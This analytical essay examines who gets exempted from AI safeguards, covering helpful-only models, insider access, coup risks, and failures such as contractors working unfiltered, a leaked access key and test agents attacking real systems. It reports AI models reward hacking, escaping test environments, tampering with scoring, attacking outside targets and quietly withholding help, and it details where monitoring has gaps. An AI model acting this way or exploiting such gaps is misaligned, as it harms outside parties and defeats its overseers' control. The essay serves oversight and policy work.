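Large organisations can avoid more data retention and human review than individuals can. Anthropic lets some keep their exemption from data retention, and Microsoft stops human review for customers it has approved for modified abuse monitoring. Those customers may have stronger security and more to lose from misconduct, but the provider is less likely to notice if one of them has a dishonest employee.

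### Advantages for large firms

Early access to a powerful security model can be worth a lot of money because a company can find flaws faster and protect itself sooner, and a security vendor can sell better products than its rivals. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. About 40 organisations had access in April, and in early June Anthropic expanded the group to more than 200 companies and governments.

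Starting with large firms was defensible because a flaw in software from Apple or Microsoft can expose hundreds of millions of people, so fixing it protects many more users than fixing a flaw in a small company's software. But the advantage has outlasted the emergency. Glasswing members keep their places without a new review, while new applicants to the top tier have no target date for a decision.

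The providers also have a commercial interest. Axios points out that selective access lets them restrict dangerous skills and still earn money from them. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their own security tools, and their rules determine which outside companies may build competing products on the same models. This gives rejected applicants a reason to want published criteria and an appeal to someone outside the company, though it doesn't show that either company has refused a rival unfairly.

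At the April launch, Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in security. Axios contrasted OpenAI's plan to admit thousands of people with Anthropic's much smaller group. But OpenAI's criteria still leave room for judgement. They include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a company with millions of customers can show more easily than a two-person firm.

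Both companies also offer financial support. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Anthropic's fund for open-source software offers $35 million in credits. These schemes help defenders who can't afford the models, but they don't help organisations that can't pass the vetting check.

### The Pentagon's demand

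The US Department of Defense sought an exemption from Anthropic's contractual limits in 2026. Anthropic did not doubt the customer's identity, but it kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and killing without human involvement. The department excluded the company from military contracts, and an appeals court upheld that decision in September.

The Pentagon has demanded permission for every lawful use, which would make the law the only limit. One argument for this is that elected officials, unlike a software company, answer to voters and courts for how the military acts. Another is that a supplier with its own list of forbidden uses could withdraw a tool that soldiers had come to depend on.

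Anthropic's refusal rests on a different principle, that a company may decline to sell its product for a purpose it considers wrong. Anthropic's limits would matter most where the law is permissive or unclear, because a ban on unlawful use would add nothing there. The exclusion also put unusual pressure on Anthropic, because the Pentagon could shut it out of a whole market, while an ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms just buys elsewhere.

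The Pentagon wanted permission for uses that Anthropic refused even to fully verified customers, so better verification could not have settled their dispute. The two sides had to agree on the uses themselves. Verifying a penetration tester, by contrast, helps the provider decide whether the person will use the model for the stated purpose.

A contract would not have been easy to enforce either. Anthropic did not monitor Claude Gov, so it would have depended largely on the government's own oversight to learn of a breach. The contract's limits could still have given officials a reason to refuse an order, and given Anthropic a legal ground to end the contract if it learned of a breach.

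Anthropic kept working with the government on access despite the dispute. In October, a month after the appeals court's ruling, the company was working with US officials to review applicants for its most permissive security tier.

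## Why developers inside AI companies are exempted

Developers inside an AI company build and test its guardrails, and they could not do much of that work if the guardrails always applied to them. For example, they can't learn how much a model knows about making a pathogen by asking a version that refuses to discuss it.

### What staff do with fewer guardrails

The best-known reason for exempting developers is to measure a model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic uses its helpful-only models to do this in fields such as biology, where the ordinary model would refuse to take part.

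Staff also need helpful-only models to test the filters. When Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers in 2025, it also ran the attackers' prompts on an unguarded helpful-only model. Without that comparison, nobody could tell whether a low success rate came from good filters or weak prompts. Helpful-only models can also play the attacker. In Anthropic's automated audits, one model talks to another to see how it behaves. Some of these conversations need a simulated user who knows about dangerous subjects, a role that an ordinary model might refuse.

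Developers need harmful examples to train filters, and a model that refuses to write them can't supply them. Anthropic used a helpful-only model to write such examples in 2025, and in February 2026 it still listed this among the uses of helpful-only models.

Researchers sometimes have to make a model misbehave in order to study misbehaviour. In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which it deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training by cheating instead of doing the task. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems, tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Another language model made up the result of every action, so no real system was at risk. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's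 public models behaved better in the security simulations, which is good evidence that the cheating was a cause.

Ordinary refusals can hold up this kind of research. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, describes an experiment in which Claude agreed to improve known ways of making a model misbehave but held back from inventing new ones. Anthropic discovered this three days later, when someone read the notebook by hand. Until then, the researchers could have mistaken a refusal for a lack of ideas. The commentary questions whether Claude should agree to such a request, since the same methods could do harm, but argues that Claude should at least refuse openly.

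Developers also use models to find faults in their own systems. Anthropic has unreleased models try to escape from its sandboxes, the isolated environments where it runs tests, so engineers can fix the weak points. Its filters block ordinary customers from doing closely related work, such as writing exploits.

The last reason is to avoid false alarms. When Anthropic searched eleven months of unfiltered conversations for harmful biology, its software flagged 1,197 as high-risk. According to The Next Web, 757 of them came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming exercises. People who build biology filters write alarming text for their work, and a live filter would probably have interrupted them constantly. Coding has a similar problem. Anthropic's monitors of internal agents raise so many false alarms that a second stage removes all but about one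 in 185 of them before a person reviews them. If those monitors blocked actions instead of recording them, they would stop a lot of harmless work.

### Helpful-only models in capability tests

Companies describe some of these tests in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model. The early 2025 card for OpenAI's o3-mini, quoted in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), describes research-only models that are "actively post-trained to be helpful", even if the answer would be unsafe. According to the card, these models lack the additional safety training of OpenAI's released models.

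Anthropic's June 2026 system card covers Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Tests of a model's different versions answer different questions:

| Version | What a test can show |
|---|---|
| Safety training and filters on | What an ordinary customer can get |
| Safety training on, filters off | What an exempt customer can get, or someone who defeats the filters |
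| Helpful-only, filters off | What someone could get after defeating both, or after stealing the model |

Anthropic makes the helpful-only version by lightly fine-tuning a production model, then checks it for remaining refusals and deliberate underperformance. The testers can then run the dangerous tasks and use the results to decide which safeguards the public version needs.

A simple formula shows what they would miss with the ordinary model. If a model refuses a share $r$ of the tasks and solves a share $s$ of those it attempts, its score is

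$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,s.$$

A model that refuses 95 of 100 tasks and solves 4 of the other 5 scores 4%. Testers can't estimate its true ability by dividing 4 by 5, because the tasks it attempted were probably the mildest. A helpful-only version might attempt all 100 and solve 60.

In OpenAI's Daybreak results, GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost none of the advanced requests even with its security filters off, whereas the permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber completed nearly all of them. Some of that difference may come from extra skill, since OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber for security work, but a test of GPT-5.6 Sol alone would have badly underestimated what the technology could do.

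The extra training that makes a model helpful-only can also change its other behaviour. Anthropic's helpful-only model invented facts slightly more often than the original, and it was much more willing to go along with system prompts that described it as having already stolen its own weights. If the training also made a model a little worse at biology, testing that model would understate the original's danger. Anthropic considers large hidden changes unlikely because the retraining is light.

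Outside testers need the same access. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, evaluators should get, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. *Model access for third parties* quotes this rule and reports that access varies in practice. OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, "railfree" access to GPT-5.6 Sol before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did not have access to a version of Fable without its strict limits on AI research.

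### The argument and its premises

The case for exempting staff has four premises:

1. A company must measure its models' dangerous abilities.
2. Refusals and filters hide those abilities.
3. The company has vetted its staff and can hold them to account.
4. The risk that remains is smaller than the risk of not knowing what a model can do.

If all four are true, the company should let some of its staff use models without the usual controls.

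Measurement is most needed when the result could change a decision. In February 2026, Anthropic reserved its expensive biology trials for models less capable than its strongest ones, because it still had to decide whether those models needed strict safeguards. Its strongest models got strict safeguards regardless, so there was less reason to test them, although a test might still show that even strict safeguards aren't enough. The measurements are also rough, because testers can't have a model help make a real weapon and use substitute tasks instead, and because experts disagree about how much hands-on skill a weapon-maker needs beyond written instructions.

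The best-supported premise is that refusals hide a model's abilities, but it justifies only limited use of helpful-only models. Staff can switch a filter off for a single test, so they need a helpful-only model only for the much smaller set of tasks that the model refuses because of its own training.

The claim about vetting and accountability is weaker. A company usually vets people for a particular job, and being a good web designer does not show that someone needs an unrestricted biology model. Governments may not accept the company's judgement either. In June 2026, the US Commerce Secretary briefly barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the order explicitly included Anthropic's own employees. Nationality is a poor guide to whether an individual will misuse a model, but the order shows that working for Anthropic was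 not enough to satisfy the government.

Developers can be held accountable only if someone notices their misconduct. According to passages quoted by thezvi, Anthropic's automated monitors cover most internal users but sample only about 0.2% of some internal traffic in which models use tools. Researchers read around 50 cases a week. The monitors check mainly for misconduct by the model, such as deceiving its user or sabotaging a task, so they may not flag an exchange in which an employee asks for something harmful and the model provides it. Anthropic aims to log all critical development work and check it for concerning behaviour by people as well as by AI systems, which suggests that its present checks on people are incomplete.

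The search for harmful biology raises a similar doubt. Staff read all 62 flagged conversations that came from neither Anthropic's teams nor red teaming, plus 30 of those from red teaming. If that was all they read, the 757 from Anthropic's own teams passed because of who wrote them. Most were probably legitimate, but a dishonest insider's conversation would have passed too.

The comparison of risks depends on how many people have access. A small team can run the tests, and giving the same model to thousands of other employees adds little to what the company knows. It does add risk. If $m$ is the chance that a person with access misuses it in a given year, and $N$ people have access and act independently, the chance of at least one misuse is

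$$1-(1-m)^N.$$

If $m$ is 1 in 10,000, a figure chosen for illustration, the chance is 0.3% a year with 30 testers and 39% with 5,000 employees. The risk of not knowing is the same in both cases, so the argument can easily justify access for the testers without justifying it for all 5,000 employees.

### Routine work, all staff and AI agents

Anthropic doesn't generally use helpful-only models in its coding tool or for ordinary advice, which suggests that the argument for exempting developers does not apply to routine work. An engineer fixing a web page, for example, gains nothing from a model that will also explain how to spread a disease.

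False alarms are a separate reason to exempt people doing routine work, but they support a narrower exemption. If a security filter keeps interrupting a developer who maintains a sandbox, the company can lift that filter for that project and leave the biology filter, the model's training and the logs in place. Testers need to see what a model can do, but that doesn't justify switching off the logs, because a record of the model's answers helps them.

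The argument also does not support exempting all staff, because many need no exemption and the others need different ones. A researcher who trains the biology classifier needs harmful examples in biology, a sandbox engineer needs a model that will attack the sandbox, and the payroll department can use the same model as everyone else. The company could still let any employee apply for an exemption, as it does with customers.

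AI agents fit the argument least well. A company can dismiss or sue an employee, but neither threat restrains a program. One person can also run many agents, which work faster than that person can read. The damage agents could do has also grown. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* described it as routine to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected a year earlier. In one case that thezvi describes, an employee's unmonitored agent started other agents on computers with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic noticed only because the agent accidentally deleted other jobs.

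Some tests need an unrestricted agent. To find out whether a model can break into a network, for example, testers have to let it try. Isolating the test environment then has to provide the protection that vetting provides for a person. The permission should therefore cover only that test and end when the test does.

### The danger of powerful insiders

The four premises treat insiders mainly as people who might misuse a model on their own. But in a paper published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2025, Davidson and his co-authors argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, and that the leaders of AI companies are among the most likely to try.

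A coup needs soldiers, officials and technicians, many of whom may refuse or warn others. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI systems that could replace these people would remove that check, and they describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could deploy AI that openly obeys only them. They could build AI with a secret loyalty, which passes its safety tests and later acts for whoever planted it. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI abilities, such as hacking, strategy and weapons design, to themselves.

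Unrestricted internal models matter most to the last of these. A model that follows its safety rules should refuse to help plan a coup, but a helpful-only model would probably assist, and could also help its user hide secret loyalties in later models.

The paper predicts that access inside companies will narrow. As models become more dangerous, fewer employees will be allowed to use them, and once AI can do AI research, fewer researchers will need access. A chief executive might still demand full access without monitoring, arguing that monitoring slows work or creates legal risk, and employees would find it hard to refuse. The executive need not have planned to seize power beforehand. Davidson and colleagues imagine a leader who asks a superintelligent model how to achieve some other aim, and the model answers that seizing power is the best way and provides a plan for denying responsibility.

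Later events support part of this prediction. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic's staff heavily use Model 2, which appears stronger than Mythos 5 and which the company does not plan to release. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that restricting Mythos also gave a few private companies the power to decide who could prepare for the threats it posed. In both cases a company had exclusive access, which is still far from the paper's worst case, where only one or two people inside the company have access. Heavy use of Model 2 across Anthropic makes it harder for an executive to conceal what the model can do.

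One reply to the concern is that the paper assumes much stronger AI than existed when it appeared in April 2025, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. Their scenarios require systems that surpass top human experts in fields useful for seizing power, and some also require armies that have already replaced soldiers with autonomous weapons. Models have improved greatly since then, which weakens the reply, but the scenarios that depend on autonomous armies still require more than access to a strong model.

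Rival companies are another obstacle, because if several have similar models, governments and competitors can use them to detect and resist an attempt. The paper accepts that a single dominant company would be more dangerous, but argues that executives or officials could still exploit their position even if there were several companies.

A harder objection is that the people who pose the greatest danger could remove the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues answer that some safeguards, such as outside oversight, are beyond one person's control, and that removing others would meet resistance. They also expect that many would-be coup leaders would take an easy chance but would not spend years creating one. That is plausible, but it gives little reassurance about someone determined and patient.

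People could also use safeguards to gain power. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* raised the possibility, without endorsing it, that leaders who fear a coup might install their own allies to supervise AI companies. This is a good reason to split supervision among several bodies that don't answer to the same person.

### Who should have helpful-only models

Davidson and colleagues' most cautious proposal is that companies stop training general helpful-only models. Testers would instead fine-tune a model for a single evaluation and perhaps delete it afterwards. In an Alignment Forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant called a similar suggestion plausible because models can be very useful inside a company without being helpful-only.

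This would work best for occasional capability tests. It would be less practical for training filters and simulating attackers, which companies do repeatedly, because staff would have to keep making new versions or keep the old ones. A model that refuses less only in biology might be a reasonable compromise, because it could write examples for the biology filter without also being willing to plan a coup. However, when Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse less in some tasks, the model also refused less in others, so the change might not stay limited to biology.

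If a company does keep helpful-only models, the paper proposes two controls on them. Staff could access the models only through an interface that logs and monitors every use, or only with permission from more than one person. Either control should apply to senior executives too. A separate team should then test the controls by trying to get unauthorised access under realistic conditions.

Logging and approvals slow research, and a court could demand the logs as evidence, which gives a company a legal reason not to keep them. These measures could also miss an employee who makes a helpful-only model without asking for one. Many technical staff fine-tune models as part of their ordinary work, and fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. The paper suggests monitoring all fine-tuning or automatically testing the resulting models, but acknowledges that staff might find ways round the tests.

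The calculation above favours giving access to a small group, because every extra person is another potential thief or attacker. But the risk of a coup is greatest when only one person has access, because nobody else can stop them. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend sharing dangerous abilities with several independent parties, such as auditors and different branches of government, and monitoring how each uses them. They would share AI research abilities with employees and auditors, so that others could detect a secret loyalty. They would give hacking abilities first to people who defend important systems. Within AI companies, they would withhold hacking abilities from executives and the staff who train models' behaviour, because these people are well placed to plant a secret loyalty.

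Both dangers are reasons to limit access to helpful-only models to a small team whose members report to different managers, and to let an outside auditor read the logs. No member could use the model in secret, and the chief executive would have to apply for access like anyone else.

### What the companies disclose

Anthropic publishes what it uses helpful-only models for, how they behave in tests, and some of the gaps in its internal monitoring. Its February report on these models does not say how many employees can use them or who approves the access, though it does give numbers for exempt customers. In September 2026, the office of US Rep. Casar published a letter in which he complained that Anthropic had not fully answered several questions, including which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach.

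Davidson and colleagues claim that employees get helpful-only models, citing OpenAI's statement in the o3-mini system card that it trains research models not to refuse. This shows that such models exist, but OpenAI does not say in the quoted passage which employees may use them. A list of who has access, or a description of how OpenAI grants it, would be stronger evidence.

In February and March 2026, METR worked with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks from AI agents inside companies. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of the results, describes the assessment as a pilot that examined whole companies instead of single models. Outsiders can learn from such an assessment how a company's agents might escape control, but not how many of DeepMind's employees can use a model without guardrails.

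Secrecy about internal use matters more when staff have a model long before anyone else. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. The paper is a guide to the reports that new laws require, and it recommends giving information about insider threats mainly to regulators, in confidence. That makes sense for the details of monitoring, which could show a dishonest employee where nobody is watching. But insider threats are a poor reason to withhold the number of people with access to helpful-only models. That number would help an attacker very little, and it would let outsiders see whether a company gives these models to 30 testers or to 5,000 employees.

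## What has gone wrong and how exemptions are controlled

For eleven months, about 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models with the filters against biological weapons switched off, because a setting meant for internal use also applied to them. Anthropic disclosed the mistake in its second Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026. The report also describes a smaller case in which contractors obtained an access key. Two weeks before the report was published, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that models it was testing without their usual safeguards had tried to attack real people and organisations. None of these cases is known to have caused serious harm, but each exposed a missing control.

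### The contractors' missing filters

Anthropic runs human feedback platforms, where people talk to its models and judge the answers. Outside vendors hire and vet many of these people. Anthropic first used its biological filters in May 2025, but they blocked nothing on the vendors' traffic until April 2026.

The contractors had about 133 million exchanges with the models, or roughly 2,700 each. According to The Next Web, the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating a fixed set of answers, so they could have asked about pathogens. Anthropic admits that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers it plans for. According to a footnote in the report, such an attacker could probably have got a job at a vendor, for example as a red teamer. A red teamer's job is to ask for forbidden things, so colleagues would not have found the questions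 odd.

A single software setting turned off both the blocking and the recording of what the classifiers flagged, so reviewers saw no alarms from these feedback platforms. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, rated the danger from its models' help with known chemical and biological weapons as "very low" while the filters were still off. The report had not considered the platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since corrected the rating to "low".

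### What the later review could not show

Anthropic still had transcripts of the conversations, so it could search them afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the human users had typed and flag harmful biology. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk:

| Who wrote the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| People in deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
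| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, though a handful of conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic reasons that a model gives meaningful help with a bioweapon only through repeated conversations over weeks.

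Thezvi disputes that reasoning because someone stuck on one step of a project may need only one answer, which a short conversation can supply. This objection is hard to dismiss for a person who already has most of the skills, but it matters less for a beginner, who would be stuck on many steps and have to keep coming back.

The search could also have missed transcripts, because Sonnet 5 read only the questions and could have passed an innocent-looking one that drew a dangerous reply. It flagged 62 transcripts, but estimating how many it missed would require knowing its error rate.

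The red-teaming transcripts leave more room for doubt. Even if 34 of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed them all about one time in 20. An impostor's transcripts would also most likely have been in this group, if Anthropic's footnote is right about the easiest way in. A few people could have read the other 348 in a few days, but they might still have struggled to tell an impostor from an honest red teamer, since both would have asked for the same things.

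The 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams raise the same problem for insiders. Also, no transcript shows what the user did with the answer or whether a friend asked the next question from another account.

The evidence makes widespread misuse unlikely. If hundreds of contractors had been working on weapons, some of them would probably have been among the 62. It is much weaker evidence against misuse by one careful person, and the filters are mainly there to stop a single person.

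Anthropic could carry out even this imperfect review only because it had kept the transcripts. If the rate was even, the contractors produced about 12 million exchanges a month. Had Anthropic deleted each one after 30 days, it would have lost 121 million of them by the time it found the problem, leaving about 12 million to search. Anthropic says the discovery means there is now an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

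### The access key

In April 2026 someone outside Anthropic told the company about a second problem on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had used a flaw to obtain an access key, which let them use models unrelated to their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability.

The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block biological content. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. The contractors did not reach the model's weights, customer data or the company's core networks. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the biological risk low.

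News stories from the same month may describe the same case. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reported that Anthropic said it was investigating access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The month, model and vendor fit, but neither story mentions the access key.

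Anthropic responded quickly after the tip, but until then it did not know that anyone was using the key. A contractor who labels data has no reason to call an unreleased model, so checking which accounts were using Mythos Preview might have revealed the problem in the first few days.

### The UK test

AISI tests what the strongest models can do, including whether criminals could use them for cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* says it deliberately tests under permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. Some of the agents it was testing had gone beyond the exercise and attacked outside targets.

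Between July 25 and 28, AISI ran 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. In ten of these runs, it found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to its technical report, which Willison quotes. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried and failed to get malicious code accepted into a real software project. AISI knows of no real-world harm. It ended the tests and quarantined the systems.

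AISI named five factors that may have contributed. Out-Law, a legal news service, mentions the disabled safeguards, the internet access and the lack of any explicit rule about what the agents must not do online. Clearer instructions may not be enough to prevent such attacks. When AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

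Anthropic had reported a related failure days earlier. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into the real systems of outside organisations during tests. The models had been told in their prompt that they had no internet access, but an error in an outside partner's set-up had connected them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later search of 481 million transcripts raised the count to four incidents, all in tests built by that partner.

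The models in all these tests lacked the security filters that Anthropic puts on its public models. Anthropic says the filters would have blocked what its models did in the three cases it first reported, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The testers removed these filters to measure the models' full ability, but a tester who removes one protection needs another to replace it. In Anthropic's tests, the only replacement was the test environment, which was set up incorrectly.

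### Recording that stays on

These failures suggest six controls for exemptions. Anthropic uses a version of each, though often for a narrower purpose than the one that failed:

| Control | What Anthropic already does | What it plans or could add | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent recording | Monitors samples of most internal users' traffic | Logs of all critical development work | Privacy, and time to review the results |
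| Narrow scope | Has cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data | Similar practices for partners that use Mythos 5 | More individual requests to handle |
| Expiry dates | Makes privileged cloud users log in again every hour | An end date on each exemption | Renewals and interrupted work |
| Second approver | Requires two people to approve access to model weights | Two approvals for helpful-only models | Delay |
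| Isolated tests | Runs high-risk security tests in stronger isolation | Reliable ways to stop tests that need the internet | Less realistic tests |
| Audits | Searches old transcripts and lets an outsider attack its monitoring | An outside review of the Risk Report | Staff time and exposure of secrets |

If the flag had switched off only the blocking, the classifiers would have kept reporting what they detected, and a reviewer could have asked why contractors were getting answers about pathogens. Blocking and recording should therefore have separate settings, ideally controlled by different teams. Microsoft and AWS already let customers record hits without blocking them, so separating the two is not technically difficult.

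A separate setting can still fail, and a broken recorder produces no flags, just like a platform where nobody asks anything harmful. Engineers can easily check for this by sending a known forbidden question through every route to the model each day and confirming that a flag arrives. They can also treat a lack of flags as suspicious. Red teamers on these platforms wrote at least 378 transcripts that looked dangerous enough to flag, so a classifier that reported nothing from them for eleven months was probably not connected.

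Sampling is a further weakness. Anthropic's offline monitors check all the written reasoning from the most common agent software, and a quarter of the potentially harmful actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of some other traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that all the security incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating happened in that last group. If the monitors sample a share $s$ of exchanges at random, the chance that they examine at least one of $n$ harmful exchanges is

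$$1-(1-s)^n.$$

With $s = 0.2\%$, a person who asks one harmful question has a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled. The chance reaches 50% after about 350 questions and 95% after about 1,500. Sampling at this rate can catch a long campaign, but it will almost always miss a single act. Even an exchange that the monitor examines can be missed, because a later step that removes false alarms also removes some real problems. In two of Anthropic's tests, that step removed most of the real problems.

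Anthropic did not record some staff activity. In one case, an employee's unmonitored agents deleted other people's computing jobs. Anthropic concluded that the agent responsible had probably meant to delete only its own jobs, but it had no record to confirm this. Anthropic says new blocking controls would very likely have stopped those agents from skipping their permission checks. Its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of its most sensitive computers.

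Anthropic's plan to log all critical development work, which it calls "eyes on everything", would close many of the gaps. But it would also put a record of almost everything the company does in one place, making it a valuable target for a thief or a dishonest administrator.

Customers face a similar trade-off. Anthropic wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days because an attack can be spread over many requests that look harmless one at a time. It says it has caught several attacks on its customers only by comparing requests over time. But a bank or hospital may be unwilling or unable to let a supplier keep its data. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic introduced a system for such customers that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This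 protects privacy better, but if the monitoring misses something, nobody can search past requests the way Anthropic searched the contractors' transcripts.

### Scope, expiry and approval

The flag that removed the biological filters was meant for a limited group but reached 50,000 outsiders. Some of Anthropic's own teams worked on the same platforms, so a setting that suited them could easily apply to everyone else. A safer design would keep the filters on by default, including for new contractors, and lift them only for accounts named on a list. A mistake in the list would then affect one account instead of a whole platform.

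Named lists create work because someone has to add each new colleague. People waiting for access may also borrow another person's account, which makes the records less reliable. Anthropic accepted a similar drawback when it stopped exempting the whole staff of large customers and began to require a reason for each person.

An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last. If the flag had expired after 90 days, the contractors would have had about 36 million unfiltered exchanges before somebody had to renew it, instead of 133 million. Whoever renewed it would also have had to ask who was using the setting and why. An expiry date doesn't help if the software renews every exemption automatically, or if a manager approves a hundred renewals at once without reading them.

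Anthropic already requires people with privileged cloud accounts to prove their identity again every hour, which makes a stolen session less useful. But this doesn't end the underlying permission, so someone who finished a biology project last year could still log in and use an exemption that nobody had cancelled. The exemption itself therefore needs an end date. A sensible date would be the end of the project, with a short extension available so that an experiment doesn't stop halfway through.

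A second approver is most useful for rare, serious decisions. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to model weights, and Davidson and colleagues propose the same rule for helpful-only models. A second approver might also have caught the faulty flag if the rule had applied to any change that removes a filter from a whole platform.

Human approval can also fail. When Anthropic checked the environments in which it trains its models, automated monitors flagged some that rewarded cheating, and human reviewers dismissed some of those warnings as false alarms. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. A second approver who sees hundreds of harmless requests could start to miss dangerous ones in the same way, so requiring two approvals for a few dangerous exemptions would be better than requiring them for all.

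None of these steps would have stopped the contractors who took the access key, because they never asked for permission. If the key had worked only for the models the vendor needed, the flaw would not have given them access to Mythos Preview.

### Isolated tests

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Its practices for outside testers, which it says it also follows, begin with a sealed test environment that has no internet access and connects only to the model. The tester should verify the seal before each evaluation. Before the main test, the model should try to escape under close supervision and report any way out it finds.

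Testers should also make sure the task can be solved. An agent that can't reach its intended target may look for another way to finish and end up attacking something else. The prompt should give limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as facts ("You do not have internet access"). In Anthropic's incidents, the models received a false statement of fact and may have explained away the evidence they found against it.

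The practices also require a monitor that can end a test, and AISI's later replay suggests that instructions alone would be weak protection. Anthropic has built a classifier for its own tests that detects attempts to escape, blocks the action before it runs, stops the task and alerts a person. Monitoring has to be automated because the failures are rare. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000, so someone who watched a few hundred runs would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

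Isolating a model from the internet makes some tests less informative. Real attackers use the internet, so a model without access may look less dangerous than it is. When a test needs a connection, Anthropic says it will work with the tester to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds, but it has not yet said that they can.

The work has taken a lot of time and staff. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still off at the end of August. In a broader security effort that began in April, before the incidents, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and stopped work on most new features. A small testing organisation could not do the same, so it would depend on the developer for a secure environment. That would give the developer some control over a test of its own model.

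### Audits

Anthropic discovered several of these problems because of something that happened elsewhere. An outsider reported the access key. The employee's agents were discovered because they deleted other people's work. Anthropic reviewed its security tests after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. That review found three incidents, and the Office of Rep. Casar later complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully answered whether there were others.

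A regular audit would look for such problems rather than leave their discovery to chance. It should start by listing every route by which a person or an agent can reach a model, then check whether the filters and the recording work on each one. An audit of only Anthropic's main products would have missed the contractors, as the February Risk Report did.

Some auditing already happens. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website or bypassing a restriction to reach data. Anthropic judged the impact of these cases minimal and said it would publish such reports more often.

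The Risk Report has had less outside scrutiny. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to oversee the company's mission, can request an external review but has not done so. Anthropic did have a Claude model compare a draft with internal documents, which took 24 minutes. The model's review described the draft as largely faithful, but criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and noted that Anthropic had removed an important incident from the public version. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these useful criticisms. But Claude is Anthropic's own product, and the report partly concerns how far people can trust it, so this review can't replace an independent audit.

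Outside auditors need to see confidential information, including how monitoring can fail. Anthropic withheld some of those weaknesses from the public report, partly so that future models would not learn about them in training. It also removed its caveats on six of the ten measures that protect its model weights. An auditor bound by confidentiality could read the withheld material and tell the public whether the conclusions are sound.

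### What the law requires

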